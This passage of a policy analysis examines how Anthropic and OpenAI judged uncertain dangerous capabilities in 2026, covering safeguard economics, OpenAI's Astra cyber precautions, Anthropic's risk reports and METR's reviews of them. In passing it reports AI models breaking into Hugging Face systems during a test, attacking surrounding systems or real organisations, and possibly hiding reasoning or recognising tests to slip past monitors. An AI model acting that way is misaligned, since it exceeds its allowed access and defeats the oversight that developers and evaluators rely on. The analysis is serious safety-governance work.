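The stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 were relatively easy to keep in place because filters for weapons-related requests affect few ordinary users and Anthropic could keep selling the model. Under those conditions, a developer can go for years without determining whether its model has the capability that tests couldn't rule out.

Under the expected-loss rule, whether to release a model with safeguards depends partly on the loss the safeguards themselves cause. Suppose again that releasing an unsafe model causes 100 times as much loss as withholding a safe one, and that safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm. If the safeguards cause 5% as much loss as withholding a safe model, releasing with them is the best choice when the probability that the model is unsafe is between about 0.06% and 8.6%. At 50%, the range shrinks to between about 0.6% and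 4.5%. At 90%, either releasing the model without safeguards or withholding it is always better. Applying safeguards by default as a precaution may therefore require more evidence when they cause larger losses.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it later held back, shows what a stricter default involves. OpenAI's framework reserves its Critical level for capabilities that create a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, this includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. At this level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

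On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. It paused internal work with Astra wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's actions as an agent. Other work continued, so OpenAI treated an unclear result as a reason to restrict development but not to stop it.

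The precautions caused substantial delays and used extra computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, and many other tasks were waiting for more secure systems. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The doubt about Astra was only partly responsible, since the two-week pause followed a separate incident in which OpenAI's models, during a test, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

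By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had reached the Critical level. It had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, and it released Astra on 3 September with restrictions on its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI kept to the default through less than four weeks of uncertainty, which is a weaker test than a year of costly precautions without knowing whether the danger was real.

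Once a developer treats a model as dangerous, the case for releasing it depends on its safeguards, and the evidence for those safeguards has the same limits. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around Astra's training, the model refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past these refusals at least once, so OpenAI also relies on filters and monitoring. In another test, the previous model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate how high Astra's true rate might be. A later addition to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

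Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, each time the company treated a model as having crossed one threshold, it had to show that the model was below the next. No model had yet required the next level's safeguards, and Anthropic had not specified them, but it expected them to include protection against theft by states, which could cost much more. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends roughly that standard of security for the whole industry. If a model could help create new biological weapons, Anthropic itself promises to extend its existing type of protection to more uses and to advise governments on detecting the threat.

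Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a model that can largely automate AI research and a clear lead over competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's own measures fall short. Neither promise applies in the more likely case of a close race with a less careful rival, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

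*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI's framework has a related exception for cases where another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it remains more protective than the other developer. The safeguards for a model whose dangerous capabilities tests cannot rule out can therefore depend on what a competitor has done, even if the evidence about the model is the same.

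## How the bar was applied in Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. It published the first that month and the second in August. METR reviewed parts of both, with access to nonpublic material. Between the two reports, several of Anthropic's tests stopped giving clear results. At each step, Anthropic could be right about the risk without having the evidence to show it, and it could change its standard whether or not it was right.

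### The February report

Anthropic rated four risks in February. One was that AI could automate so much research, especially AI research, that progress would speed up sharply. That could upset the balance of power between nations, or let AI systems with dangerous goals escape human control. The company called this risk "very low". It argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and so was far from automating all of the company's research.

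Most of its tests no longer showed this clearly. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal research set. The designer of another set had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. The test therefore could not rule out that ability, though the score does not prove that the model has it. However, the model solved fewer than half of 45 hard software problems. Anthropic also estimated that its models were improving at a fairly steady pace, but it had low confidence in that estimate.

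The conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6, given up to three months of improvements to the software around it, could more likely than not replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. Staff explained that the model could not manage a week-long task with unclear goals and did not know enough about the company to set priorities.

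METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found several faults in the survey. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was that the chance was below 50%. The survey's title named the safety level it was meant to rule in or out, and one table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which might have nudged staff towards low answers. METR also doubted that people judge AI's effects on their work accurately, based on its own trials with programmers.

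Five of the 16 had first chosen a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly. In the original version of its review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR then updated the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the point.

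### What 16 answers can show

If the 16 were a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff and all had said no, up to 17% of the staff could still have said yes, at 95% confidence. The five initial yes answers suggest a share between 11% and 59%. But the share of staff who hold an opinion matters less than how likely that opinion is to be right.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of staff would say yes if the model could do the job, and 20% would say yes if it could not. If the answers are independent, a developer that started from even odds would put the chance that the model can do the job at about 1 in 65,000 after 16 noes, but at about 11% after five yeses and 11 noes. Almost all of the survey's apparent strength therefore depends on how Anthropic handled five answers.

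Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers. Someone who said no because they had a harder threshold in mind would have kept their answer, so the follow-up could only make the result less worrying. Still, correcting a misunderstanding improves a survey, and METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five.

The answers were probably not independent either. The 16 worked at the same company, used the same model and could have discussed it. If a shared impression would have led them all to the same answer, 16 noes would only halve the odds, just as a single no would. Asking more colleagues would then add little, for the same reason that more variations of one test prompt add little.

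The wording also limited what the survey could show, even if everyone answered accurately, because an employee who put the chance at 49% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. A developer that tolerates a 1% risk learns almost nothing from hearing that the chance is below 50%. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting staff write in any percentage. The staff's explanations were arguably better evidence than their votes, because others can check a claim that a model fails at week-long tasks.

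### A right conclusion from weak evidence

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought the evidence in the report was not enough to show this. Based on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had privately shared more material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but still inadequate.

METR relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the months in which people had used the model without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. The lack of such reports is better evidence than months without a biological attack would be, because many people try to automate research and would have reasons to announce a success, whereas few people attempt an attack. But this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. By May, the company had also introduced a more capable model,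 Claude Mythos Preview, which METR's review did not cover.

METR also questioned Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had tried to show that its model could not fully automate research, and inferred from this that the risk was low. METR accepted that full automation was not close, but was uncertain whether this was enough to make the risk low. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

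In February, Anthropic still asked whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job, but in practice it accepted weaker evidence than before. It acknowledged that the ability was "not as straightforward to rule out as it was for past models", yet reached a very favourable rating based on staff opinion. In 2025, by contrast, it had added safeguards as a precaution when it could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help with weapons.

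Outside testers had the same difficulty with the next model. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not establish one. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to automate a research project lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and partly on the model's mistakes, such as misreading detailed instructions and choosing poor measures of success.

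### Why the misalignment rating rose in August

The August report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including one called Model 2 that staff used heavily but the company had no plans to release. Two ratings rose by a step, and the threshold for automated research changed.

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable model covered | Claude Opus 4.6, available to the public | Model 2, for internal use only |
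| Risk from misaligned models | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Risk from automated research | Very low | Low |
| What Anthropic argued its models could not do | Fully automate the work of researchers | Double the pace of AI progress |

Anthropic attributed the higher misalignment rating to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These were the attacks on real organisations that Anthropic had found by searching old test transcripts.

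Anthropic still argued that the risk was lower. Mowshowitz goes through that argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic divides misalignment into the kinds it knows about and the kinds it may have missed. For each, it considers how likely the problem is, how much harm it would cause, and how much of that harm safeguards would fail to stop. These claims imply that the total risk is very low, but Anthropic rated it "low" as a precaution because its uncertainty had grown.

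An example with invented numbers shows how that is consistent. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the argument is sound and 5% if it is not. If there is a 2% chance that the argument is unsound, the overall risk is about 0.2%. If that chance rises to 20%, the overall risk rises to about 1.1%, even though the argument itself has not changed. Anthropic had reason to revise its estimate of this chance after the incidents, because its models had done things that its tests before release had not led it to expect.

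The claims also tend to fail together, which makes doubt about any of them more serious. One claim is that the models have little ability to do things in secret, such as planning harm without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that if this is wrong, many of its other claims fail too. Mowshowitz accepts the claim for now, but points out that most of the support for it comes from tests, and a model with strong hidden abilities might recognise that it was being tested. He agrees with the rating of "low", and would have chosen it even if he had found every claim convincing. He adds that the total risk could not have been rated "very low", because Anthropic rated one component of it, the risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned, as low.

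In August, then, Anthropic counted uncertainty against its models, which is the right response to weaker evidence. It is less clear what the higher rating changed. In February, the company had already described all four risks as low and judged that the benefits of continuing its work outweighed them. "Low" was therefore acceptable before the misalignment rating rose to it, and the rise did not reach any limit the company had set. Because the ratings are words, outsiders cannot tell how much more risk would be too much. The tolerated risk may have stayed the same all year, but they cannot confirm that either.

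Anthropic did respond to the incidents in other ways, and by late September it had reported slowing some of its training to improve safety. Axios reported in August that the company was not slowing development broadly.

### The new threshold for automated research

In February, Anthropic described the dangerous level of automated research as the ability to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, first-rate research teams. By August, it was using a more specific test of whether progress had become twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed it up. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company chose that point because AI systems that can improve themselves might start to become a problem there.

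Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the new threshold, but with less confidence than in earlier reports. Its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", so a better score on them would not show whether a model was close to the threshold. A threshold based on the pace of progress avoids this problem because Anthropic can keep measuring that pace after models have saturated its tests. It also addresses METR's objection that progress could speed up dangerously before AI automated everything.

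The drawback is that Anthropic can recognise a doubling of the pace of progress only after several models have arrived faster than expected, when some of the extra progress has already happened. METR had recommended in May that the company publish signs that would appear sooner, such as its spending on different parts of AI research.

Whether the standard became stricter or looser depends on which part of the old wording it is compared with. Doubling the pace is much less than full automation, so a model could cross the new threshold without meeting that part of the old one. "Dramatically accelerate" had no number attached, so someone might have applied it to a speed-up of 50% or of 500%. Nobody can show that a company has crossed a threshold it has not defined, so setting a specific figure made possible the dispute that followed in November.

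Anthropic changed the threshold in its policy after the February report and judged its models by the new wording in the August report. It had not rated models on that scale in February, so readers could not compare the two findings directly. Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to understand but acceptable. He objects to the practice of changing thresholds. He expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, any leading developer would rewrite the threshold or work around it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that no threshold covers. He does not want thresholds to be permanent, because companies would then avoid setting strict ones, but he wants much stronger reasons for loosening them, especially when a decision is pending.

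### METR on misalignment

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August misalignment rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

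The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited weakens with every new model. Tests were also becoming less able to support it, and METR had found in June that its hardest tasks could not set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. If the next model is much more capable, the same tests, safeguards and training could leave Anthropic facing a much higher risk without a clear sign of it.

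The public version left out examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, since some could help a model or an attacker avoid the monitors. But whenever a company withholds unfavourable evidence, even careful readers of the rest will tend to be too confident that the risk is low.

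### METR on automated research

METR published two documents on automated research on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because a company sets an early warning below the level it considers dangerous.

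*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report, which gave different impressions of how close the models were to doubling the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

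Both versions can be accurate, but they support different decisions. Suppose the private estimate meant a 40% chance that the models had crossed the threshold. "Not yet" would then be more likely true than false. Under the expected-loss rule, though, Anthropic should act as if the models were below the threshold only if the loss from missing a crossing would be at most 1.5 times the loss from a false alarm. Few people would accept that ratio for a warning about AI that speeds up its own development.

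The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out of the same investigation. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers between 12 August and 29 October. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

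Part of that estimate came from an index that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, scores on the index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. More benchmark scores would narrow the interval but would not necessarily show which assumption was right, so the range of estimates could still include values above and below two however much Anthropic tested.

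A speed-up can also have causes other than AI, such as hiring. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. How close a model is to the threshold therefore depends on whether the threshold counts all of the acceleration or only the part AI caused.

Staff opinion was again unreliable. In February, the typical participant in the survey of 16 estimated that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, while Anthropic's best estimate was that its models were improving at a steady pace. In informal polls in October, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. People who write code many times faster may still wait just as long for training runs, and their experiments may still fail.

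METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, the company did not want confidential details to help its competitors speed up. METR was allowed to list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy, wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This defence is stronger here than it would be for most other risks, because if the danger is that AI development will speed up too much, publishing ways to speed it up could add to that danger. Redacting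 the details also suits a company that wants to keep its lead, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions serve which purpose.

METR's conclusion that the risk was low may well be correct. METR had far better grounds for it in November than in May, but the public gained less. Anthropic had redacted nothing from the May review, so readers could follow each objection and judge it for themselves.

### Checking claims or publishing evidence

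Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) argues that the most urgent need is for much more concrete public evidence about the risk of losing control of AI and how companies manage it. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Many proposals call for outside evaluators to verify companies' safety claims. She considers this work valuable but less urgent, because she thinks most current claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control.

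Cotra expects three benefits from publishing it. Companies could copy and test one another's methods, which is difficult to arrange privately between competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast than the companies' employees, could help set standards. The public could also judge whether the evaluators were careful or too friendly to the company, which it cannot do from the verdict alone.

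The reviews of Anthropic's reports largely support her view. METR could show that the statement about "none" of the 16 staff was inaccurate, because it was a precise claim about a countable fact. METR could not verify "very low" in the same way, so it could only gather other evidence and form its own opinion, which readers then had to weigh against Anthropic's. Two organisations that agree on a rating may also have different levels of risk in mind.

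Verification is still needed because some evidence will stay confidential, and an evaluator with access can at least report that it exists and whether it supports the company's claims. Without METR's October review, readers would not have known that the unpublished examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker. Cotra accepts that limited staff time and companies' trade secrets make full openness unachievable. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it published an account of its methods but not its prompts or code.

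The case for secrecy is also much weaker for some evidence than for the rest. Details of how Anthropic trains its models could help a competitor, but it would not help a competitor to know the wording of the February survey question, the lowest answer on offer or the number of people who first chose a different one. The strength of the survey's evidence depends on those details.
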